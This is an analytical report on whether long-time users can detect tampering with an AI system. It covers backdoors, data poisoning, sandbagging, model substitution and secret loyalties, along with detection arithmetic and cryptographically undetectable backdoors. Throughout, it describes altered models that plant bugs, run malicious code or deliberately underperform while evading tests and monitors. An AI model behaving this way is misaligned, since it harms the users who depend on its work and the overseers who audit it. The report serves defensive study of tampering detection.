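# Can experienced operators notice when a familiar AI system has been tampered with?

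## What counts as tampering, and what an experienced operator has to go on

Someone tampers with an AI system when they deliberately change the model, its training data, its instructions or the software around it, and hide the change from the people who rely on the system. Security teams look for such changes with scanners, checksums and tests. People who work with one system every day may also be able to help, because they know how it usually behaves and could notice a difference. In this report, an operator is anyone who uses, supervises or audits an AI system as part of their work, and familiarity is the knowledge that comes from repeated use of one system.

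A software developer who has used the same coding assistant every working day for a year knows which libraries turn up in its code, which mistakes it tends to make with dates, how long it takes on a large file and which requests it refuses. An attacker might then alter the assistant through a poisoned dataset or a doctored checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained model). *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that either can make a coding agent run malicious code. The altered assistant may still write the same sort of code and pass the same tests. Whether the developer has any chance of noticing depends mostly on what the attacker changed and how much of the assistant's work the developer can see.

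### Kinds of change, by what they leave in view

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* distinguishes triggers that are fixed strings, such as a rare word, from triggers that are properties of the input: its topic, a date, an author, or the codebase a file comes from. There is very little to see when the trigger is absent. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared poisoned agents with clean ones on ordinary tasks and found that they performed equally well, so testing ability on normal inputs gave "no hint" of the backdoor.

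Users may still stumble on a trigger by accident. When Microsoft presented a scanner for backdoored models in February 2026, it reported that partial or garbled versions of a trigger often set off the backdoor too. Accidents are more likely when the trigger is common. Banerjee, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, imagines a coding agent that plants subtle bugs whenever it detects an American codebase, at a rate within the normal range for AI-written code. But Banerjee doubts this scenario, because a trigger that common would quite plausibly fire during testing before release. An obscure phrase would be safer for the attacker, but it would affect only the few codebases that contain it.

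Poisoning means planting harmful examples in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. It is one way to install a backdoor, but it can also cause misbehavior that needs no trigger, such as skipping a check on user input slightly more often than before. The developer could see each lapse by reading the code, but the increase in lapses is much harder to notice, because any single one looks like the ordinary mistakes the assistant has always made.

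Unlike a backdoor, a broad shift affects a model's ordinary answers, for example through a warmer tone, a political slant or a general loss of skill. IAPS's *AI Integrity* separates sabotage, which degrades a model's abilities, from subversion, which turns the model to the attacker's purposes. It treats systematic political bias as the least worrying form of subversion because standard evaluations catch it fairly easily. But evaluators can ask hundreds of questions on sensitive topics in an afternoon, while a user who mostly asks for help with spreadsheets might not encounter the slant for months. The report also describes a more sophisticated form of subversion, the secret loyalty, in which a model works towards some actor's goals across many situations and needs no trigger. To a user, that could look like a series of individually defensible choices.

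A model sandbags when it deliberately performs below its real ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. From the outside, a sandbagging model just looks weak. An operator who used the model beforehand could notice the drop, but one who has only used the sandbagging version would think its performance was normal. Taylor and colleagues point out that developers could also cause sandbagging by mistake, for instance through a shallow attempt to remove dangerous knowledge.

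Model substitution means serving users a different model from the one they believe they are using. The motive may simply be to save money. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe a provider's incentive to replace an expensive model with a smaller one or a compressed copy of the original. A provider trying to avoid detection could send only some requests to the cheaper model, or recognise well-known test questions and send those to the genuine one. Day-to-day users might then see more of the substitute than testers do.

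An attacker can also tamper with what surrounds the model without changing the model itself. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, a doctored copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension was available for about eleven hours on 29 October 2026 in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor, and affected at most 5,000 users. The malicious code ran in the background, separately from the model, so even perfect knowledge of the assistant's habits would probably not have helped users notice it. Tampered instructions can leave more visible signs. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes a text file in a Downloads folder that contained instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to install a malicious package, an action a user could in principle notice.

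### Who can see what

An everyday user sees little besides the system's answers, but a professional developer working with a coding agent can often also read the reasoning the model writes before it acts and the log of the commands it ran. These records can be more useful than a year of experience. In an example from Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues' *Kerkoporta* (2026), the agent's closing reply mentioned only the task the user had asked for, while the reasoning and the action log contained the hidden step. A developer who read only the reply would have had no sign of that step to notice, however well they remembered the agent's usual behavior.

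Testers inside a laboratory can keep a version fixed, give the old and new models the same prompts, and sometimes examine a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and its internal activity as it runs. Auditors, who come in specifically to look for faults, have whatever access the laboratory grants them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *secret loyalties in government ai* describes an experiment in which auditors uncovered a planted goal only when they had the model's weights and training data, while a team that could only question the model failed. It adds that most outside auditors can also only question the model. Microsoft's scanner needs the model files too, so it does not work on a model that customers reach only over the internet.

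The people who know an AI system well tend not to be the ones who can inspect its internals. An everyday user may have spent thousands of hours with a system without being able to see how it works. The testers in Taylor and colleagues' exercise could probe the models' internals, but they were three or four people with a combined 160 working hours for five models they had never used before. Familiarity would be most useful to someone who also has access to the internals, and that person usually works for the developer.

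### The cues that familiarity supplies

Software can often identify a model by its writing style. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which trained classifiers told the text of different models apart about 98 percent of the time, and larger models from smaller ones in the same family about 80 percent of the time. When they used such classifiers to distinguish four models from their compressed copies, the classifiers did no better than guessing. No people took part in that test, but the results suggest that a regular user might well notice a swap to another company's model and would have little to go on with a compressed copy. Asking the model does not help much either, since models correctly answered questions about their size or compression less than 5 percent of the time.

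An assistant's typical errors are perhaps the cue that takes longest to learn. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed engineers at two points in time and found them still checking output and adjusting their trust at both. One engineer described having been overconfident about configuration templates that the assistant got "completely wrong". Such experience teaches developers where to look for errors, but it also makes them more likely to miss flaws that an attacker plants in the kinds of work the assistant used to do well, because they check that work least.

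An operator can easily notice a change in speed or refusals, but can also easily attribute it to something other than tampering. A smaller or compressed model often answers faster, but response times also vary with the load on the provider's servers. Refusals can also change when the model has not. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) notes that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not, so a company that changes supplier may meet new refusals from the same model.

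Success on known tasks is the most reliable of these cues, because the operator already knows the right answer. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of models that grade essays, compared five pairs of model versions and found that every update changed how severely the model graded. During the study, the provider also restricted access to one of the older models. The researchers detected this within hours by rerunning a fixed set of test prompts they had saved, but few people keep such a set for the tool they use every day.

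### Sensing, describing and attributing a change

Noticing can mean three different things. The developer may sense that something is off, perhaps because reviewers are sending back more of the assistant's code. It is harder to identify what changed, for example that the assistant now leaves out a permission check in code that handles logins. To attribute the change to tampering, the developer has to rule out an update, a new filter, an unlucky week and a change in their own requests. An operator can manage one of these without the next, and a vague sense of trouble justifies a closer look but hardly an accusation of tampering.

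Even specialists have difficulty identifying why a model behaves oddly. Microsoft observes that both benign failures and malicious acts can produce behaviour that resembles a backdoor. Abraham and Bucknall found that when a system changes but keeps its name, outsiders cannot directly tell whether the change comes from the model or from the software around it. Taylor and colleagues built this problem into an auditing game in which one team plants faults in models and another tries to find them. The first team gave some honest models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages or piling up double negatives. The searching team correctly judged that these models were odd but misidentified the cause.

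Scoring this kind of judgement requires both a hit rate, the share of altered systems that people flag as altered, and a false alarm rate, the share of unaltered systems that they flag as altered. In the first phase of that game, the searchers flagged one of the two sandbagging models and all three honest ones, so their hit rate was 50% and their false alarm rate was 100%. Five models are far too few to estimate either rate, as Taylor and colleagues say, but the example shows why a hit rate means little alone, since someone who flags every system will have a perfect hit rate.

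The value of a flag also depends on the base rate, or how common tampering is among the systems people are judging. As an invented example, suppose operators monitor 1,000 systems and attackers have altered ten of them. The operators are good, flagging eight of the ten and wrongly flagging only a tenth of the rest.

| | Flagged as altered | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered with | 8 | 2 | 10 |
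| Unaltered | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| All systems | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Eight of the 107 alarms are correct. In the auditing game, two in five models were sandbaggers, and the searchers knew to expect some. An office worker whose assistant seems strange has no such reason to suspect tampering, and an innocent explanation is usually more likely.

### A baseline that moves

Even an unaltered model does not reliably give the same answer twice. Developers can set a model's "temperature", which controls how much chance enters its choice of words, with zero being the most repeatable setting. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at zero and still got distinct outputs in about 24 percent of runs from one small model and 9 percent from another. At 0.7, almost every run differed. Much of this variation is harmless. In *Co-Located Tests, Better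 AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature zero produced between six and eleven versions of the code in each experiment, all of them correct and differing only in details like variable names and comments. A familiar user therefore learns a range of normal answers, and an attacker can avoid notice by keeping the altered model's answers within that range.

Updates then shift the range. Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see without public disclosure. They sort these updates into changes to the model, changes to the system around it (instructions, filters, the routing of requests between models), and changes that make a chatbot differ from the programmers' version of the same service. In their study, one model name covered ten releases in nineteen months, and none of the nine providers they examined published a way for outsiders to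 verify which model was answering. A silent update is tampering if the provider means to conceal it from users, rather than carelessly failing to announce it, but users see the same thing either way.

The developer with a year's experience of "the same" assistant may thus have experience of several, and only some of it carries over from one to the next. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of chat logs, found that users' ways of phrasing requests settled as they got used to GPT-3.5, but that people who moved to GPT-4 began varying their wording again, about as much as beginners do. On Reddit, according to *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), users treat new releases as changes to a familiar system and discuss how its reliability and continuity have changed. So people do notice some changes, or believe they do. But users also learn from frequent updates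 that a change of character is normal, so if an attacker tampered with a system on the day of a release, they would already have an innocent explanation for any change they noticed.

### What kinds of evidence exist

The question has three parts: long familiarity with one system, a hidden change to it, and an adversary who chose the change to escape notice. Few studies combine them. Taylor and colleagues included an adversary and a hidden change, but their searchers were unfamiliar with the models. The survey of software engineers followed people through continued use, but nobody tampered with their tools. Hu and colleagues and Syros and colleagues measured what altered models do, which helps establish what users could notice but not whether they would. Records of real updates are closer to daily use, but they have other weaknesses. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) compares public reviews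 of the chatbot app Character AI across versions. It doesn't follow any individual from before an update to after it, so a change in ratings could partly reflect a change in who was writing reviews.

Other evidence is less direct. It comes from experiments with secretly altered assistants and from doctors, pilots and plant operators whose instruments misled them. A direct test would recruit people with months of experience on one system, let an adversary alter it for some of them without warning, and leave it unchanged for the others. The second group is needed to count false alarms.

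## What probability and theory say a familiar user could detect

If a backdoor's trigger is rare, most users will never have a chance to notice it, however well they know the system. A broad shift in behavior affects every day's work, but the user has to distinguish it from ordinary variation in the answers. Simple calculations show how hard both are to detect, even for someone who pays perfect attention.

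### How often a user would meet the trigger

Let p be the share of interactions that contain the trigger, q the chance that the user notices something when the backdoor fires, and n the number of interactions. In a single interaction, the user catches the backdoor with probability pq and fails to catch it with probability 1 − pq. If the interactions are independent of one another, the chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − pq)^n. The chance of noticing at least once is therefore:

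1 − (1 − pq)^n

Suppose a developer sends a coding assistant 12,500 requests a year (50 on each of 250 working days), and one request in 100,000 contains the trigger. Even if the developer would notice every time (q = 1), the formula gives only about a 12% chance of noticing within a year, because that is the chance of sending the trigger at least once. The chance falls to 6% if the developer would notice half the time, and to 1.2% if they would notice a tenth of the time. The developer would need about five and a half years to have an even chance of sending the trigger once, and few models stay in service unchanged for that long.

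When pq is this small, the result depends almost entirely on the product of the three numbers. A developer who raises q from 10% to 50% by starting to read the assistant's action log gains as much as one who uses the assistant five times as long. Experience might even lower q, since people tend to check a system less once it has proved reliable.

Users can do much better by pooling what they see. The table assumes that each user makes 12,500 requests a year and that everyone reports oddities to the same place.

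| Who is watching | Expected firings in a year | Chance that someone notices, if q = 10% | Chance that someone notices, if q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user | 0.125 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 users, all equally likely to meet the trigger | 125 | over 99.9% | 71% |
| 1,000 users, only one of whom can meet the trigger | 0.125 | 1.2% | 0.1% |

The second row is encouraging, but someone would still have to identify the genuine reports. At q = 10%, the 1,000 users would send about a dozen genuine reports. If they also reported one harmless oddity in every 1,000 interactions, they would send another 12,500 reports. An analyst might find the genuine ones by looking for a feature that several reports share, but only if users included their full prompts, which many companies would not allow.

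The third row covers an attacker who aims the trigger at a single victim, for example by using the name of one company's private codebase. For the other 999 users p is zero, so pooling their reports with the victim's does not improve detection. An attacker who needs the backdoor to fire only once is even harder to catch, because the victim has one opportunity to notice it. The probability that they do is q, however long they have used the system.

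Real triggers do not always occur independently, although the formula assumes they do. A backdoor that switches on at a certain date has p = 0 until that day, so no amount of earlier use can reveal it. After that, every user may encounter it at once, and a pool of users would probably notice quickly, though perhaps too late to prevent the damage.

The trigger may also be more common than the attacker intended. In some of the models Microsoft tested for its scanner, a single token (a word or a piece of one) from the full trigger was enough to set off the backdoor. If that raised p to one in 1,000, the developer would meet the backdoor 12 or 13 times a year. Even with q at only 10%, the developer would have a 71% chance of noticing within the year. This is probably an ordinary user's best hope of noticing a backdoor, and it depends on the attacker having been careless.

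### How many answers it takes to see a broad shift

Suppose that the assistant has always got 5% of its answers wrong and that after tampering it gets 7% wrong. The standard formula for comparing two error rates, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of answers needed on each side of the change:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

In the standard sample-size formula for comparing two error rates, 1.96 holds the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a real change. Telling error rates of 5% and 7% apart takes about 2,200 outputs from before the change and another 2,200 from after it. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, smaller shifts take far more outputs to detect.

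| Error rate before | Error rate after | Judged answers needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 46 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 7% | 2,200 |
| 5% | 5.5% | 31,000 |

Someone must have judged each of these answers right or wrong, which is a much stricter requirement than having used them. A developer who carefully checked all 50 answers a day would need about nine weeks before the change and another nine after it. One who checked a tenth of them would need more than a year and a half on each side. The tasks would also have to stay much the same, because moving to a harder project could easily raise the error rate by two percentage points by itself.

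The same arithmetic limits how much familiarity can help here. A developer with enough experience to know the old error rate exactly would not need the 2,200 answers from before the change. They would also need fewer answers afterwards, because only the new error rate would have to be estimated, but they would still need about 1,000. Real memories are much less exact, and a few embarrassing failures can easily distort them.

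Experience helps more when the developer can use it to choose which tasks to check. If all the extra errors fell in one kind of task that made up a tenth of the work, such as code that handles logins, the error rate in that task would jump from 5% to 25%. A developer who kept a separate count for login code would need only 46 judged examples of it on each side of the suspected change, which would take about 460 answers of all kinds per side to collect. But keeping many separate counts makes false alarms more likely. Someone who watches 20 kinds of task, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, has a 64% chance of at least one even if nothing has changed.

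Changes that show in nearly every answer are far easier to notice. If an assistant that used to open one reply in ten with a compliment now does so in nine out of ten, an everyday user is likely to notice within a handful of replies. An attacker who wants to escape notice therefore has good reason to avoid such changes. To detect small shifts, an organisation would do better to save a set of test questions and count the answers than to rely on users' impressions. Researchers have run statistical tests of this kind on commercial services, as a later section describes.

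### Flags, false alarms and base rates

Signal detection theory offers a way to measure how well someone tells altered systems from unaltered ones, separately from how readily they raise the alarm. The measure is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 5% becomes −1.64. An operator who flags 80% of altered systems and 5% of unaltered ones has a d′ of about 2.5, which is very good. A more suspicious operator who flags 95% of altered systems and 80% of unaltered ones has a higher hit rate but a d′ of only 0.8. An operator who cannot tell altered systems from unaltered ones has a d′ of zero, whatever their hit rate. Every operator has a d′ of zero for a backdoor that leaves ordinary answers unchanged and has not yet been triggered.

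As the earlier table of 1,000 systems showed, most flags are wrong when tampering is rare. Bayes' rule gives the exact chance that a flagged system really is altered:

(hit rate × base rate) / [hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

If an operator flags 80% of altered systems and 5% of unaltered ones, and one system in 1,000 has been altered, the operator would correctly flag 80 out of 100,000 systems and wrongly flag 4,995. About 1.6% of the flags would be correct. At a defence contractor where attackers had altered one system in 20, about 46% of the flags would be correct.

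The operator could also demand stronger evidence before speaking up. With the same d′ of 2.5 but a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, about one in five of their flags would be right, but the share of altered systems they caught would fall to 27%. To catch more altered systems while also raising fewer false alarms, they would need a higher d′, meaning a better ability to tell altered systems from unaltered ones.

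An easier improvement is to ask another operator. One operator's flag multiplies the odds of tampering by 16 (80% divided by 5%). If a second, equally good operator independently flags the same system, the odds rise by another factor of 16, and the chance of tampering goes from 1.6% to about 20%. A third independent flag raises it to 80%. But independent flags are hard to get. If three colleagues in the same office all notice a change on the morning of an update, they are probably reacting to the update, and the first complaint may have led the other two to look for problems.

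The absence of a flag is also evidence, though weaker than a flag. When this operator does not flag a system, the chance that it has been altered falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 4,700. That drop applies only to the kind of tampering the operator can detect 80% of the time. Years without a complaint barely change the odds that a system contains a backdoor that has never been triggered.

### When experience produces sound intuition

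The 80% hit rate in these examples is an assumption, and it may be far too high. Whether long use could produce a rate close to that depends on what people can learn from experience. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied how fire commanders and other professionals make good decisions under pressure. They had expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

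Kahneman and Klein both accepted the psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation calls up something the expert has stored in memory. This requires an environment with regular cues and a chance to learn them through long practice with fast, unambiguous feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Interviewers later worked out which cues the nurses were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A user's inability to say what is wrong with an assistant is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the complaint.

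An assistant's ordinary behaviour meets both conditions reasonably well, since its habits are fairly stable between updates and a developer often learns within minutes whether a piece of code runs. Signs of tampering are harder to learn because an adversary chooses which ones appear. Kahneman and Klein argue that nobody can learn to predict share prices from public information, since the price would already reflect any cue that worked. Similarly, once a sign of tampering becomes well known, a competent attacker may be able to test for it and remove it before releasing the altered model.

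Feedback is the weaker point. The nurses had seen many sick infants, and each infant's condition soon showed whether they had been right. Most users of AI systems have never knowingly worked with a tampered one. Usually nobody tells them when they miss a backdoor, and they may never learn that a suspicion was wrong. Feedback might even mislead them, as it does in what Kahneman and Klein, borrowing the term, call "wicked environments". Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid, and who infected them by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands to check. In a milder case, a user might suspect sabotage, complain, find the assistant back to normal after a routine update, and conclude that the complaint exposed something.

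Skill in one part of a job may not carry over to another, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". In one of their examples, which is close to the problem of detecting tampering, auditors who are expert with hard data such as accounts receivable may do much less well with indications of fraud, where someone is also trying to deceive them. The example fits the general pattern, but the evidence for it is thin because it came from a personal communication by the psychologist James Shanteau. Kahneman and Klein also find that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because correct and incorrect intuitions feel the same.

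A good argument on the other side is that a person can learn what is normal without ever seeing tampering, and then notice departures from it. Kahneman and Klein count recognising anomalies as a mark of real expertise, and mention physicians who realise that a case fits no familiar category and start a deliberate search for the diagnosis. This skill needs only experience of normal behaviour, which long-term users have plenty of. It would let them sense a change, but it would help less with describing the change and very little with deciding whether somebody caused it on purpose.

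Kahneman and Klein would probably not rely on intuition to detect tampering. They recommend that lenders use algorithms to identify the few loans that will go bad, because human judgement does worst when outcomes are rare and cues are weak. Tampering is presumably rarer than bad loans. But they also say that a good algorithm needs a body of similar past cases and conditions stable enough to keep it from becoming obsolete, and defenders against tampering have neither.

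### Cues that the attacker did not choose

An attacker has to make the altered model seem normal to users without ever having fully seen what those users consider normal. The attacker may have run the model through the standard tests, but they do not know what a particular accountant asks it or which of its mannerisms that accountant expects. A change that looks harmless on a benchmark might stand out in an unusual part of one person's work.

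There is direct evidence that attackers leave unintended marks. Besides the loose triggers, Microsoft found that backdoored models tend to process the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, which produces a distinctive attention pattern. The trigger also makes the output much less random, because it steers the model toward one particular response. And the models tend to memorise their poisoning data especially well, so testers can extract fragments of it, including the trigger. Microsoft's scanner combines these signs to reconstruct likely triggers. In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, it was effective and produced few false positives.

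An everyday user cannot see most of these marks. The attention pattern is visible only to someone with the model's files, and ordinary conversation would not bring out the memorised data. The collapse in randomness could in principle show up as an oddly fixed answer, but only after the trigger had appeared. The scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, and less well on backdoors that produce varied output, such as insecure code. The developer worried about subtle flaws in an assistant's work therefore faces one of the harder cases for the scanner too.

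### Backdoors that nobody can find by asking questions

These marks come from particular attacks, and a better attacker might not leave them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that there are backdoors no practical test can detect. They imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of past applications, but this would miss misbehaviour on rare inputs. The firm could then tell paying customers which tiny details of an application to change, perhaps the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model always approves it.

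In the formal definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. The first trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and also produces a secret key. The second uses the key to flip the classifier's decision on any input by altering that input very slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient observer without the key can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one. An observer is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, the usual definition of a practical computation. The proofs cover three constructions.

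| Construction | Models covered | What the observer can examine | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Any classifier | Answers to questions of the observer's choice | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | Everything, including weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
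| Random ReLU network | Networks with one hidden layer of simple on-off units | Everything, including weights | Planted clique, and through it sparse PCA, is hard |

The signature construction matters most for everyday users, because they too can only ask questions and read answers. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The attacker adds a step that runs alongside the original classifier and checks whether part of each input is a valid signature. If it is, the added step determines the output. Otherwise the classifier behaves exactly as before. Finding even one input on which the two versions differ would require forging a signature.

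In the exposure formula, this drives p to practically zero for everyone except the attacker. A user with perfect attention and memory could ask questions for a lifetime and have no realistic chance of setting off the backdoor. The proof puts no limit on q. When the attacker uses the backdoor, the recipient sees a wrong answer and may well notice it. For example, a loan officer might wonder why the model approved an applicant with no income. But even a collection of such cases would not help anyone construct a new one, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

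Someone who can inspect the model's weights has a better chance of detecting a backdoor. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the verification step remains explicit in the weights, where an inspector could easily discover it. The other two constructions remove that weakness for two narrow kinds of network. The attacker runs the correct training procedure on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers that set up the network's first layer. The tampered numbers contain a hidden pattern, but an efficient observer cannot tell them from ordinary random ones. However, the attacker activates these backdoors by adding the same secret key to every input, so an observer who has one example of an altered input can alter any other input in the same way. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) provides working code for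 the cosine version.

### Whether the assumptions still hold

All three proofs depend on some mathematical problem being hard, and AI systems solved several supposedly hard problems during 2026. As of early December, the proofs' assumptions still stand.

One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and cryptographers can build digital signatures from any of them. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which include a signature scheme. An attacker who had relied on a weakened scheme would have to switch to a different one. The theorem would fail only if no one-way functions existed, and then most of modern cryptography would fail too.

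The lattice assumption came closer to being broken. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the hard problem is to find short steps between its points. In November, Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on some problems about structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a review group of cryptographers, reports no improvement in attacks by conventional computers on mainstream lattice systems or in quantum attacks on unstructured ones. Goldwasser and colleagues rely on arbitrary lattices, without the special structure that the attack exploits. Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that the other three papers Anthropic released with the attack support the security of lattice systems.

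The backdoor proofs do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October. The hypothesis was that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve, and OpenAI's new algorithm is faster than that. The proofs need only the much weaker condition that no polynomial-time method exists for their own problems. The algorithm has also had no practical effect so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that its best version amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input that could fit in a computer.

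The planted clique problem is to determine whether someone has hidden a group of mutually connected points in a large random network. This is easy when the group is big, and *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) improves the methods for groups of about the square root of the network's size. For much smaller groups, no polynomial-time method is known despite decades of effort. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) proposes a new encryption scheme that relies on this difficulty.

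If one of these assumptions proved false, specialists would gain a new way to inspect models. It would help everyday users very little, because it would require heavy computation rather than a skill that a person could learn through practice.

### How far this applies to language models

The proofs that a backdoor can survive full inspection cover much simpler models than today's assistants. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), they apply only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. An inspector of such a network knows what untampered weights should look like on average, and the proof shows that tampered weights match. Nobody has a comparable description of the weights of a trained language model. Goldwasser and colleagues also left open whether these backdoors would survive the further training that most networks go through.

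One later approach extends the full-inspection result to language models in principle. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that scrambles a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes such constructions as "far from practical". Another team built cryptographic checks into the weights of a language model, so that even an inspector with full access could not trigger the backdoor. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, an inspector might still be able to tell that something was there.

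Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who can only poison the training data cannot use the labels on poisoned examples to install a trigger rule with this kind of protection. If a model can learn the rule from poisoned examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training procedure. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the model, and the attack fails. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the secret rule was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

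This result mainly helps investigators who already have a case to examine, because the proof assumes a defender with full access to the model and a supply of inputs known to trigger the backdoor. An everyday user has neither. Kaneko also distinguishes working out the trigger rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, and the proof covers only the first. It does not apply to attackers who can edit the weights directly.

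A backdoor can escape an ordinary user's notice without cryptographic protection if it doesn't affect ordinary work, and existing backdoors do this well. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents matched clean ones on normal tasks, and Microsoft says that backdoored models "behave normally under almost all conditions". TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* reports a November 2026 demonstration in which Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, altered a tiny part of an 8-billion-parameter coding agent. The agent worked on a server problem as expected for three turns, and then a routine error message triggered the backdoor. One demonstration cannot show how often such attacks succeed, but a user watching those three turns would have had nothing to notice. Anyone who had both the original and altered files could have found the change immediately by comparing them.

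## Experiments on what heavy users learn to see, and on spotting deception

The formulas in the previous section depend on q, the chance that a user notices something wrong, which has to be measured and probably varies a great deal from person to person. The best evidence that experience with AI can raise q comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They tested how well people could tell AI-written articles from human ones, and people who used AI for their own writing did far better than the rest.

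### Recognising AI prose

Russell and colleagues hired readers on Upwork, a freelancing site, and gave them non-fiction articles in batches of 60. Half of each batch came from American publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic, and a language model wrote the other half from the same headlines. For each article, readers decided whether a human or an AI had written it, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their decision in a paragraph. They never learned which of their answers were wrong.

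OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first batch. Four readers who rarely used language models, or did not use them for writing, caught 57% of these articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human-written ones. Five readers who regularly used language models for writing caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 3%. The first group's d′ was therefore about 0.1, and the second's was about 3.3. Yet the first group was almost as confident, with an average confidence rating of 4.0 against 4.4.

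Frequent use did not guarantee the skill. One of the four weak readers, who worked in finance and operations, used ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama every day but not to write. Russell and colleagues chose their experts partly by test score. They recruited ten people who edited AI text and used language models often, then screened them with five articles that most of the original readers had misjudged. Five people passed, and four of them scored at least 90% on the full batch. The other six recruits did not qualify, so the 93% partly reflects this selection.

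The four later batches are a fairer test because the same five experts judged new articles, some written by models they had never used. In the table, a hit is an AI article the experts labelled correctly, and a false alarm is a human article they labelled as AI. The averages come from the individual scores.

| Source of the AI articles | Hit rate, majority vote | Hit rate, average expert | Hit rate, weakest expert | False alarm rate, average expert |
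|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 93% | 87% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 94% | 80% | 10% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 95% | 87% | 4% |
| o1-pro | 97% | 79% | 17% | 3% |
| o1-pro, told to avoid known clues | 100% | 74% | 0% | 7% |

By majority vote, the experts misclassified one of 300 articles. They flagged none of the 150 human articles, though with a sample that small the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2%. The vote worked well partly because the experts looked for different things. For example, about two thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude mentioned someone called Emily or Sarah, but only one expert picked up on names. The experts' opinions were therefore more independent than those of colleagues who all react to the same update.

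For the last batch, Russell and colleagues paid each expert to list the clues they relied on, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told OpenAI's o1-pro to write articles that would fool a reader who followed it. Four experts still caught between 87% and 100% of the articles, though one of them also flagged 23% of the human ones. The fifth caught none. That expert had come to treat slang and contractions as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used plenty of both. An attacker who knows what one particular user looks for may be able to fool that user completely and still fail to fool another.

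The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, including words that AI overuses, such as "testament" and "crucial". They mentioned sentence structure in 36%, such as a habit of listing exactly three items. Other clues were faultless grammar, a lack of surprises, and quotations in which every speaker sounded alike. Inexperienced readers considered some of the same features but misread them. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI, and they expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than AI, although people make more.

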